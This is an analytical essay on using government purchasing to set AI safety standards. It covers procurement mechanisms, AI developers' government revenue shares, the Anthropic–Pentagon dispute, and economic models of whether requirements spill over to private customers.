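# Government purchasing power as a lever for AI safety standards

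## What does it mean to set a safety standard by buying?

Procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies under set rules. Governments have long used it to pursue aims beyond a good price. In the early twentieth century the British government wrote fair working conditions into its contracts, and the United States later required its contractors to adopt policies on racial and gender balance in their workforces. Arrowsmith (2010), in *Horizontal Policies in Public Procurement*, prefers to call these aims "horizontal policies" because the older term, "secondary", implied that they mattered less than price.

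AI safety is a recent addition to the list. The idea is that a company wanting public money would have to test its systems, secure them and report their failures, and would end up doing so for all its customers. The requirement would then become a de facto standard, one that most of the market meets even though no law requires it to.

### One purchase, from start to finish

Suppose a US federal agency that pays benefits wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. The agency has to follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memorandum that covers each stage of an AI purchase outside national security.

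The agency starts by working out what it needs. It brings together staff from several departments, lists the risks and decides whether the use is likely to be "high-impact", which roughly means that the system's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone. A chatbot that gives out opening hours is probably not high-impact, but one whose answer determines whether a claimant gets paid is. Staff then study the market and, where they can, watch vendors demonstrate their products in realistic conditions. Deciding not to buy a chatbot at all is also a safety decision, and the agency can still make it at this point.

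The agency then issues a solicitation, often called a request for proposals, which lists its requirements and invites bids. Agencies sometimes skip the competition because only one supplier can provide the product. The agency compares the bids, tests what the vendors offer, picks a winner and signs a contract. An official must authorize the system before it goes live. After that, the agency monitors the chatbot's performance and eventually renews the contract or closes it out.

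An agency can introduce a safety demand at several points in a purchase, and the choice affects how much the demand matters. A bid must meet every minimum requirement to be considered at all. Meeting an award criterion only earns a bid points, so a bidder can trade it against price. Suppose an agency gives up to 60 points for price, 30 for the quality of the answers and 10 for safety testing. A vendor that has done no safety testing loses 10 points, but it still wins if its answers are as good as its rival's and its lower price earns it 15 more points. If the agency had made safety testing a minimum requirement, it would have rejected that bid before looking at the price.

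A minimum requirement is not always the better tool. Arrowsmith points out that scoring lets the buyer see what a benefit costs and cap what it pays, whereas a fixed condition hides the cost and can shut out firms that cannot comply. Buyers can also combine the two. For example, a library buying computers might require that a certain share of them work for disabled visitors, then give extra credit to bids that go further. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) normally requires purchasers to publish the weight of each criterion in advance, so a bidder can calculate what safety is worth to the buyer before spending anything on it.

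A contract clause applies later, while the vendor carries out the contract. It can require the vendor to keep testing the chatbot, or to warn the agency before changing it. A mandatory clause also acts as a minimum requirement, since procurement law often forces the buyer to reject a bidder who won't accept it. The main weakness is enforcement. Arrowsmith notes that a buyer may struggle to prove measurable damage from the breach of a social condition, and that ending the contract brings cost and delay. South Africa addressed this by writing specific financial penalties into its regulations.

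The last route is the approved-supplier list. In a cooperative purchasing agreement, one US state runs a competition and negotiates a contract, and other states and cities buy from it without running their own competitions. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* describes a similar system that California is building for its own departments, with shared contracts and a marketplace for generative AI tools. A safety condition for joining such a list, or the lack of one, affects every order that follows. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari warn in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that shared agreements can lock many jurisdictions into the same poor terms.

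### What "safety" covers in a contract

The word "standard" has no single meaning in these documents. The most familiar meaning is testing before delivery. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies, as far as practicable, to test competing products before choosing one and to secure the right to keep testing afterwards. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the real workload and be kept from the vendor, because a vendor that has seen the test questions can tune its product to them.

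For security, the agency needs to know that outsiders cannot read claimants' records or tamper with the chatbot. For a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, security also means preventing theft of the model, which depends on how the company protects its own computers. Incident reporting requires the supplier to tell the buyer when something goes wrong, and could also cover faults that first appeared at another customer.

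The product can also change after purchase, so an agency that tests one model in March may find its claimants talking to another in June. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, proposes that cities treat a model as infrastructure that needs upkeep, with numbered versions, periodic review and agreed triggers for shutting it down. The federal rules are weaker on updates than on testing. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if it fails. It asks them to consider requiring notice of new features.

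Contracts can also limit behaviour. *The urban right to AI* recommends specifying what a system may not do as well as what it is for, and one of its examples is an evaluation tool that officials later use for punishment. Such a limit restrains the buyer at least as much as the vendor.

Finally, a government can ask how the developer manages risk: who in the company decides that a model is fit for release, what tests it must pass first, and what happens if it fails. California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) moves in this direction. In it, Governor Gavin Newsom told two state departments to recommend certifications in which companies "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against misuse of their technology, including the spread of child sexual abuse material and violations of civil liberties.

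That last demand, unlike a test of the chatbot, concerns how the company works. This is one of the main distinctions in Arrowsmith's classification. A government can require contractors to pay fair wages to the people working on its contract, or to everyone they employ. Company-wide demands usually cost suppliers more, so they tend to raise prices and reduce the number of bidders.

European Union law also limits the conditions that public purchasers can set. Under the procurement directive, conditions must be linked to the thing purchased. They may concern how it was produced, even where this leaves no trace in the finished product, but purchasers may not require bidders to have a particular corporate policy on social or environmental responsibility. A requirement that the developer tested the purchased model for dangerous capabilities before release probably counts as a condition on production,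 while a requirement that it maintain a safety policy for every model it trains looks much more like a prohibited demand for a corporate policy. This distinction is awkward for AI because much of what matters in frontier AI safety, such as protection against theft or the authority to halt a release, is a property of the company.

In practice, the boundary between setting terms for one contract and regulating a firm's wider conduct can be unclear. Arrowsmith gives the example of a clause requiring that supplies be made without pollution. The clause formally covers one contract, but the firm may have to change its whole factory to comply. A developer that sells the same underlying model to all its customers is in a similar position if the buyer's condition concerns how that model was trained. If the condition concerns a filter that sits on top of the model, the developer can add it for the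 agency without changing the product for other customers.

### Protecting the buyer, or changing the market

Much of the writing on this subject conflates two aims. A government may want its own chatbot to be safe, for the sake of its claimants and its reputation, or it may want to use its purchases to make chatbots in general safe. The first aim can succeed while the second fails. If the vendor builds a separate version to meet the government's requirements and leaves its ordinary product unchanged, the agency gets everything it asked for but private customers gain nothing. Government buying sets a de facto standard only if the second aim succeeds.

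Two American executive orders show how different the aims can be. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, in the Federal Register (2025), directs agencies not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, but adds that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". On paper, the order covers only the government's own purchases, though a vendor may still change the model it sells to everyone. Newsom's order for the State of California, by contrast, describes procurement as one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior".

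The federal memorandum belongs with the first of these. In it, the Office of Management and Budget expressly excludes government policy on how others use AI, and exempts widely sold products in which AI is a side feature, such as spelling correction in a word processor. Under its testing terms, a vendor may not forbid an agency to share test results internally, but the memorandum does not guarantee any right to publish them, so a private firm considering the same chatbot may learn nothing from the government's tests.

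The aim also affects the choice of mechanism. Governments have bought accessible computers partly to serve their own staff and partly to get manufacturers to develop affordable models for everyone. Arrowsmith observes that a mandatory requirement may be necessary for the second purpose, because it guarantees the manufacturer a market. If accessibility only earns points when bids are scored, a company could invest in it and still lose to a cheaper bid.

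### The case for the lever, and two doubts about it

Advocates argue that companies have a reason to give governments what they ask for, because governments have large budgets and rarely build AI systems themselves. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, add that technology companies do not want to sell one system in California and a substantially different one in New York or Texas. If that is right, a big enough buyer's terms could become national or even global standards. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a purchaser can influence a weapon's design before anyone deploys it, whereas a legal review assesses whether the finished capability is lawful.

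Governments can also often set standards through procurement without a new statute. Arrowsmith reports that the US government seems to have pursued workplace equality through its contracts because a bill would have struggled in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* similarly presents the California order as faster than legislation, with standards that would control access to the state's market from July 28, 2026. That overstates the order Newsom signed, which required only recommendations by that date, so the state would still have to write the rules.

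The third argument is that other buyers follow the federal government. Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Don’t Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, expect "cascading effects" from federal rules. States and cities often pay for AI with federal grants that carry federal purchasing conditions, consult federal guidelines when spending their own money, and buy from many of the same vendors. Private buyers might also copy federal terms. After the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, issued an AI clause in autumn 2026, Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, proposed borrowing its structure for private contracts. This is one blogger's proposal, and a standard would require many more like it.

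One objection is that governments have too little leverage. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and objects that a contract, unlike a statute, binds only the parties who signed it. She is writing about the military's use of AI, but the same limit applies to a contract for a benefits chatbot. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she also explains that federal agencies usually buy AI as ordinary software, on commercial terms. An agency that wants something unusual therefore has to ask the vendor for an exception.

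Vendors sometimes refuse to disclose information that agencies need. Polsky and Doty describe a public agency that was supposed to compare bids for translation software on performance, but a potential vendor wouldn't disclose its product's accuracy, saying the figure was proprietary. In response to such problems, the GovAI Coalition, a partnership of more than 150 American public agencies, drew up a common fact sheet on training data, testing and performance, which is harder for vendors to refuse than a request from a single agency. The coalition also drafted contract terms that require the vendor to complete the fact sheet and keep it accurate.

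Hickok and Hu argue in Issues in Science and Technology that strict terms wouldn't drive companies away, because successful businesses are unlikely to leave so large a market unserved. They may be right, but that depends on how large public sales are compared with a vendor's other income. It is also hard to judge from present contracts how much influence government purchasing could have, because governments have barely used it. Kim and Kesari analyzed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

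The other doubt is that governments want too many things from the same purchase. The agency buying its chatbot under the Office of Management and Budget memorandum has to consider safety, privacy, ownership of data, value for money and the danger of dependence on one vendor. It is also meant to favour American products. These aims need not conflict, and some support one another. An agency that can switch vendors easily, for example, is in a better position to insist on safety. But a scoring table has only 100 points, so giving points to a new goal leaves fewer for the others, and each extra minimum requirement may rule out a bidder.

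The problem is most severe with local preference, which means any advantage given to domestic bidders, from extra points to a ban on foreign suppliers. A ban excludes foreign vendors before the agency compares bids. If the vendor with the best safety practices is foreign, the agency can't choose it, no matter how many points it gives to safety.

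## How large a customer is government in the AI market?

Most estimates put public procurement at about 12 to 16 percent of GDP, depending on the country and on what statisticians count, such as whether they include the operations and medicines that public health insurance pays for. This figure is a poor guide to what a government can demand from an AI company, though people who favour purchasing standards often quote it. Government's share of purchases varies widely between markets. Governments buy nearly all fighter jets, for example, but hardly any restaurant meals. A vendor deciding whether to accept an unwelcome safety condition cares about how much of its own income it would lose by refusing.

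Total government spending on technology isn't a much better guide. The US federal government is the world's largest single buyer of IT services. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis of the federal market by the consultancy TBR, estimated federal IT spending at close to $130 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. But that money covers everything from payroll systems to data centres, and the leading AI companies have become very large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualised revenue (what a full year would bring at the recent pace of sales) of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a regulatory filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about $50 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About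 $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

The two companies' combined annual revenue is now about as large as that entire federal IT budget. Governments around the world would have to spend almost $16 billion a year with them to account for even 12 percent of their sales.

### What the developers earn from government

The best figures are for Anthropic, which had to describe its government business in a lawsuit and later in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In early 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to a Reuters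 summary of the filings, published in The Standard. He put existing and expected Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million a year.

Anthropic's executives put the company's annualised revenue at $14 billion in mid-February, and a CNBC report that LightSource republished put it at nearly $20 billion by early March. The half a billion dollars forecast from the public sector would have been 2.5 to 3.6 percent of those totals. That share is probably too high, because it compares a forecast for the whole year with sales near the start of it. The same half a billion dollars is 0.6 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic reported for October.

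Anthropic's prospectus shows that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This isn't quite the same measure as "public sector" revenue, which may include sales that reach agencies through contractors, and the president's order had disrupted federal business by the time the prospectus appeared. But both figures are far below 12 percent.

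Announced contract values can also mislead. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it spend up to $200 million on each, but it may spend far less. When Anthropic won its award in July 2025, its annualised revenue was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. If the department had spent the full amount within a year, it would have supplied 5 percent of that revenue. By October 2026 Anthropic's revenue had grown twentyfold, so the same $200 million would have been 0.25 percent.

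| Company and date | Total revenue | Public-sector revenue | Ceiling of 2025 US defence award | Ceiling as share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | about $20 billion, annualised | over $500 million expected for 2026 (about 2.5%) | $200 million | 1% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | about $81 billion, annualised | under 1%, from contracts with government agencies | $200 million (agreement since lost) | 0.25% |
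| OpenAI, November 2026 | about $50 billion, annualised | not available | $200 million | 0.4% |
| Palantir, 2025 | about $4.5 billion, full year | $2.4 billion (53.7%) | not comparable | not comparable |

Google and xAI won defence awards with the same ceiling in 2025, but both belong to groups that earn most of their money from other things, so the same ratio would mean little for them. A larger group can also depend on the government for more than AI sales. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in its listing documents that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. In principle, an agency unhappy with xAI's safety testing could threaten to withhold rocket launch contracts as well as chatbot contracts. Procurement rules exist partly to prevent such bargaining. European rules, for example, require contract conditions to relate to the thing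 purchased.

The clearest contrast is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, government agencies and companies. By TBR's figures, it earned more than half of its 2025 revenue from government contracts, so it can hardly give up its main customer over an inconvenient testing rule. But Palantir mostly builds systems around models that other companies have trained. Government therefore has strong leverage when it asks Palantir for activity logs or access controls, but much less influence over how a frontier developer trains a model or decides to release it.

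Even when government sales are a small share of a developer's revenue, they can be enough to make it accept a requirement that is cheap to meet. Suppose a developer sells $500 million a year to governments at a 30 percent profit margin, which earns it $150 million. If an agency's testing requirement costs $50 million a year to meet, the developer should accept it. Suppose instead that the agency wants a longer safety review before every release, and the delay loses the developer 1 percent of its $81 billion in total sales. At the same margin, it would lose about $240 million in profit, so it would do better to give up the government's business. All of these figures are invented except the $81 billion, but they illustrate why the conditions that would change a frontier developer most are also the ones it has the most financial reason to refuse.

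Vendors also think about future sales. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's annualised public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars within five years. Private demand could weaken before then. The filing that gave the $81 billion figure also contained a warning that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its annualised revenue then stayed flat through October and November, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A developer whose private sales have stalled has more reason to accept a government's terms. Even so, $5 billion in public sales would be only about 6 percent of Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

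### Deals for a dollar

Revenue is an especially bad measure of the government's size as a customer when the price is nominal. In 2025 OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration to offer ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations, to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. At that price, OpenAI would have earned $100 if a hundred agencies had accepted. Rivals made similar offers.

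Vendors presumably accept such prices because they expect other benefits. Staff who have spent a year with one chatbot may not want to learn another, and a government customer is a useful reference when selling to a bank or a hospital. Similarly, TBR expects OpenAI to gain only modest revenue at first from replacing Anthropic at the Pentagon, but thinks that becoming the default choice for defence buyers will bring follow-on contracts and support OpenAI's valuation. ChatGPT is now on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that 3 million civilian and military staff use.

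An agency paying $1 has little money to withhold, but it can withhold a foothold in government, which may be worth much more to the vendor. That gives government more leverage than the revenue figures imply. Once the vendor has the foothold, though, the agency can no longer bargain with it. After a year, with thousands of employees relying on the product, the agency has to negotiate a real price and is in a worse position to ask for anything else. A vendor charging almost nothing can also easily justify refusing expensive extra testing. An agency that wants safety terms in a $1 deal should ask for them before it accepts.

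### Leverage through other customers

Government can also influence a developer through the developer's other customers. The most direct route is a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to impose a contract term on its subcontractors. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes the Defense Department as the federal government's biggest technology buyer and argues that its conditions can become de facto rules beyond military systems.

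The action against Anthropic gives some idea of how much business is exposed in this way. The supply-chain designation required companies to stop using Claude in work directly tied to the department. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the company could lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department. Ramasamy warned that if contractors cut ties, the expected half-billion dollars of public-sector revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether", which suggests that much of that revenue was to come through contractors.

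Contractors' dependence on a model can also work against the government, because the more suppliers rely on the model, the more the government harms its own projects by excluding it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, Microsoft, which owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told the court that government suppliers would face significant costs in removing Anthropic's software and that some might find no alternative.

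Software companies that build on a model also risk losing government sales. Figma, which makes design software, uses Claude for the AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it told investors that Anthropic's dispute with the government might harm those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A company in this position may press the developer for a model that agencies will accept, or switch to a rival's.

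Resellers can both strengthen and weaken the government's leverage over AI developers. OpenAI now sells models to US defence and civilian agencies through Amazon's cloud business. Palantir's FedStart programme, which Anthropic joined in 2025, does much of the work of getting other vendors' products through federal security approval and monitoring them afterwards. Such services make federal requirements cheaper to meet, so more developers are likely to accept them. But if a reseller can satisfy a requirement with its own monitoring software, the developer doesn't have to change its model. And when the agency's contract is with the reseller, a safety term binds the developer only if the reseller passes it on.

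The last group is private customers with no government work at stake, who may still take a government's decision as a signal. The Standard lists examples that Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, gave the court. One financial technology company cut a contract from $10 million to $5 million, saying that the situation with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more. Another customer paused a $15 million contract. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. A partner working on a project for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival's model, which Smith said cost Anthropic more than $100 million in anticipated revenue.

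Rao estimated that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least four times the revenue the company expected from the public sector. On these numbers, most of the government's power over Anthropic came from its effect on other customers.

These estimates warrant caution. Anthropic was asking a judge for urgent relief, so it had a strong incentive to present the harm as large and immediate. The losses Smith itemized come to about $300 million, and most of that was business the company hoped to win or was still negotiating. The rest of Rao's estimate depended on a guess about how many customers would interpret the government's action as broadly as possible.

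The worst fears didn't come true in the following months. In April Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By the middle of the year its annualised revenue was $47 billion, CBS News reported, even though the president's order had cancelled more than $200 million in federal contracts. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but private customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers. In its October prospectus the company still said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), and companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a document.

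The customers who did pull back were also reacting to something much harsher than a purchasing requirement. The government had called Anthropic a danger to national security, and nobody knew what it would do next. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of the company's models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. The department was using regulatory power, which a government has no matter how little it buys. A developer that only failed an agency's safety test would lose that agency's business and perhaps some of its contractors' business. A bank would have little reason to halve its order unless it thought the test had found a fault that mattered to banks.

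## When does a government requirement spread to what everyone else buys?

If a developer tests its model more thoroughly to win a federal contract and then sells the same model to a bank, the bank gets a better-tested product, even if it doesn't know about the government's requirement. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a change in what private customers buy or suppliers offer caused by a rule that covers only government purchases. Spillovers can also be negative, leaving private customers with less of what the government wanted. Most research on spillovers concerns environmental purchasing.

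### How private buyers react

*Buying Green* (Marron 1997) analyses what happens when a government switches from an ordinary product to a cleaner one while private customers can still buy either. The outcome depends largely on whether the cleaner product gets more or less expensive to make as output grows.

Suppose vendors sell independently tested chatbots for $50,000 each, and 50 private firms each buy one. Testers are scarce, so each extra test costs more than the last. For every $1,000 increase in price, vendors supply one more tested chatbot and one fewer private firm buys one. Government agencies that used to buy untested chatbots now order 20 tested ones. The price rises to $60,000, and vendors supply 60 tested chatbots, 20 to the government and 40 to private firms. Total sales of tested chatbots rise by only 10 because 10 private firms stop buying them.

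The other 10 are a private offset, a reaction by private buyers or sellers that undoes part of a change in government buying. When agencies stop buying untested chatbots, the ordinary product in this example, their price may fall and more firms may choose them, which adds to the offset. *LEED Adopters*, by Simcoe and Toffel, points out that this requires private buyers to regard the ordinary product as a close substitute for the tested one.

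The result reverses if a bigger market makes testing cheaper. Suppose there are again 50 private customers paying $50,000 each, but each extra sale lowers the price by $500 because vendors can spread the cost of developing the tests over more sales. The government's 20 orders lower the price by $10,000, which attracts 10 more private customers. Their orders lower it by another $5,000, which attracts 5 more, and so on until 20 extra private firms have bought tested chatbots. Total sales rise by 40, twice what the government ordered.

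A developer can test an AI model for dangerous capabilities once and then sell it to millions of people, so the cost of testing per customer falls as sales grow. But the supply of specialists who can supervise each installation is limited, and a government that hires many of them may leave fewer for hospitals and banks. Requirements for the model itself should therefore spread more easily than requirements for skilled labour at every site.

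Marron also warns that a purchasing policy can raise an industry's total output, and that the extra production sometimes does more environmental harm than the switch to cleaner products prevents. Similarly, if cheap, well-tested chatbots led many organizations to automate decisions that people used to make, the total number of failures could rise even if each chatbot failed less often.

There is little evidence that private offset is common. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, found no clear examples in green purchasing. The closest case was green electricity, where suppliers seem to have spent government subsidies mainly on marketing rather than new generating capacity.

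*The greener, the better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) examines how publicly traded American companies responded to a federal programme that favours products made with recycled material. The programme covers about a sixth of the federal procurement budget. Using data from 2007 to 2019, the paper compares how companies changed after winning their first green contract with how other companies changed over the same period. Winners' emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5 percent, and their labour productivity rose by 10 percent. Their sales to private customers also increased, whereas an offset within the company would have reduced them. The winners had not been cleaner than other companies before the contract.

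This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The study found no detectable fall in the winners' total emissions. The winners already differed in size from other companies before their first contract, so their growth may have had other causes. Some of their new private customers may also have come from competitors, in which case purchasing across the whole market became no greener.

### Which suppliers choose to bid

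In Marron's model the government buys off the shelf, but in a real procurement a supplier that dislikes the requirements can choose not to bid. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2016), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, added this choice to the theory and concluded that green purchasing has limited potential as an environmental policy and can even be counterproductive. The outcome depends mostly on how many polluting firms invest in cleaner technology in order to compete.

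Suppose five vendors could supply an agency's chatbot and two of them already pay for independent testing. If the agency makes testing a minimum requirement, those two will bid. The other three may decide the contract isn't worth the expense and keep selling untested chatbots to private customers. The agency gets a tested product, probably at a higher price because it has fewer bids, but no vendor has changed what it does. A weaker requirement that all five already meet would change nothing either, and one so strict that nobody bids would leave the agency without a chatbot.

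A requirement has an effect only if it goes beyond what at least one vendor does now and is still cheap enough for that vendor to accept. SNS's *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control* (2015), a research brief by Lundberg and Marklund, adds that the requirement must be stricter than existing law.

Swedish cleaning contracts suggest that buyers often miss this range. Economists collected data on 337 public procurements of indoor cleaning from 2009 and 2010, covering 722 contracts and 4,699 bids. They counted a firm as a potential bidder if it had bid for at least one contract in the same local labour market. They estimated how different environmental requirements affected a firm's decision to bid, the number of bids and the chance that a bid would qualify, controlling for factors such as contract size and the number of competitors. A requirement that is costly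 to meet should deter some firms, so if none stay away, the buyer is probably asking for something that firms already do.

Most of the requirements had little effect on who bid. Firms were more likely to bid when the buyer asked for eco-labelled cleaning products, presumably because those already using them saw an advantage. Rules about chemicals didn't deter firms, but they led to more disqualified bids, perhaps because bidders misunderstood them. The clearest deterrent was requiring an environmental management system, a set of internal procedures for handling environmental matters, which reduced the number of bids and made bids more likely to be disqualified. Overall, according to SNS, the requirements were too low to affect suppliers' behaviour.

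The study recorded which firms bid but not how they cleaned, so some may have changed their methods without the data showing it. The requirement that seemed to cost firms the most was for a management system, which concerns paperwork and organization, and a firm can have such a system without polluting any less. An agency that requires an AI developer to have a written risk policy could run into the same problem. The study also found that only about 10 percent of the procurements mentioned any plan to monitor environmental performance.

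Two years of bids can't show slow changes in a market. Charlotte Leire and Carl Dalhammar reviewed longer-term evidence for the Swedish Competition Authority. According to IIIEE, their environmental economics institute at Lund University, they found cases of private buyers adopting practices from public procurement. The outcome depended on other factors, including labelling schemes and talks with industry.

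The size of the buyer matters too. Strömbäck (2015), in *The Role of Buyer Power in Public Procurement Auctions*, found that Swedish suppliers were more likely to bid when the public buyer had a larger share of the market, even after controlling for the strictness of its environmental requirements. He also found that strictness varied widely between authorities, with little sign of coordination. Many small public customers with different tests would be unattractive to an AI developer, because it would have to pay for each test separately and could earn only a little from each customer.

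### One version, two versions or none

A vendor that meets a government requirement can choose whether to apply it to what it sells everyone else. A cleaning firm can use eco-labelled soap at the town hall and ordinary soap in the office next door, and a software company can build a separate version for the government.

The choice can be illustrated with a simple model. The model is not taken from the studies above, and its figures are invented. It needs five quantities:

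- G is the vendor's yearly profit from government sales, before the cost of meeting the requirement.
- F is the yearly cost of meeting it.
- S is the extra yearly cost of maintaining a separate government version.
- P is the vendor's yearly sales to private customers.
- c is the share of P that the vendor would lose if it applied the requirement to everyone.

If the vendor leaves the government market, it earns 0 there and its private business is unchanged. If it builds a separate version, it gains G − F − S. If it sells one version to everyone, it gains G − F − cP. The cP term accounts for private customers who may dislike the slower releases, higher prices or extra refusals that come with the requirement.

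Suppose G is $100 million, F is $20 million and P is $20 billion. The table shows how the vendor's best choice depends on the other two numbers.

| Cost of a separate version (S) | Private sales lost (c) | Gain from a separate version | Gain from one version for all | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 0.1%, or $20 million | $50 million | $60 million | One version |
| $30 million | 0.5%, or $100 million | $50 million | −$20 million | Separate version |
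| $90 million | 0.5%, or $100 million | −$10 million | −$20 million | Leave |

The requirement reaches private customers only in the first row, where applying it to everyone costs less than maintaining a separate version (cP is below S) and the government's business is worth more than the total cost (G exceeds F + cP).

G appears only in the second of these conditions. A government that doubles its AI budget gives the vendor more reason to keep selling to it, but doesn't make one version more profitable than two. In the second row of the table, raising G from $100 million to $400 million would make a single version profitable, at $280 million, but a separate version would earn $350 million. Arguments for using purchasing power that rest on the size of public budgets tend to leave this out. A government that wants one version for everyone has to make the product harder to split or make the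 requirement less of a burden on private sales.

Growth in private sales makes the problem worse whenever c is positive. In the first row, the vendor chose one version when its private sales were $20 billion. If those sales grew to $81 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026, losing 0.1 percent of them would cost $81 million instead of $20 million. A single version would then lose the vendor $1 million, while a separate version would still earn $50 million, so the same requirement would no longer spread.

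Requirements that private customers want, or at least don't mind, are much easier to spread. If c is zero, one version earns $80 million and there is no reason to pay for a second. Some customers might pay more for a safer product, which would make c negative. Vendors would make the improvement without the government only if private customers valued it enough to cover the whole cost. Suppose better incident reporting costs $20 million a year and would bring in $10 million of private business. No vendor would do it for private customers alone, but it is worth doing for everyone if the government's $100 million depends on it. Government purchasing power works best on improvements like this, which private customers want but won't fully pay for.

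A vendor can't limit company-wide practices, such as protection against theft or the authority to halt a release, to a government version, however much it spends. Guarding the government's copy of a model does little if a thief can take the same model from the company's commercial servers. The vendor therefore has to comply everywhere or stop selling to the government. With c at 0.1 percent, it would comply and gain $60 million. At 0.5 percent, it would stop selling, and the government would lose a supplier without making anyone safer.

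Among other simplifications, the model treats each lost dollar of private sales as a lost dollar of profit, although the vendor would also avoid the large expense of running AI models for those customers. At a 30 percent profit margin, c could be more than three times as high before the vendor changed its choice. The model also covers only one year at a time, while a vendor may accept losses now to win later contracts. The biggest practical difficulty is that an agency can't observe c. The vendor has the best information about how its customers would react, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate the damage.

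### What AI companies have done so far

AI companies already make separate versions of their models for government. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models built exclusively for national security agencies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Only people working in classified environments can use them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can operate at the top-secret level.

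Claude Gov refuses less often than the ordinary Claude models when working with classified material, and it is better at languages and dialects that matter to national security. But Anthropic said that it went through the same safety testing as all its Claude models. The company therefore offered separate products where government and private customers wanted different behaviour, but used the same testing process for both. The three-option model would predict roughly this, since a second testing process would add costs, and few private customers would object to sharing the first.

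OpenAI and xAI have also made military versions. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reported in September 2026 that the Defense Department had adopted ChatGPT Mil as an everyday assistant, along with Grok for Government. These products show that at least three leading developers can afford to make a separate version for a customer as important as the Pentagon, but not how much it costs them.

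A separate government version of a product can take months to arrive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in February 2026. In mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that it was still a few weeks away. Some of those five months may have gone on security approvals or negotiations instead of engineering. Whatever the cause, any delay that comes with a separate version is a disadvantage for the vendor, and it leaves the agency using an older model in a field where new ones appear every few months.

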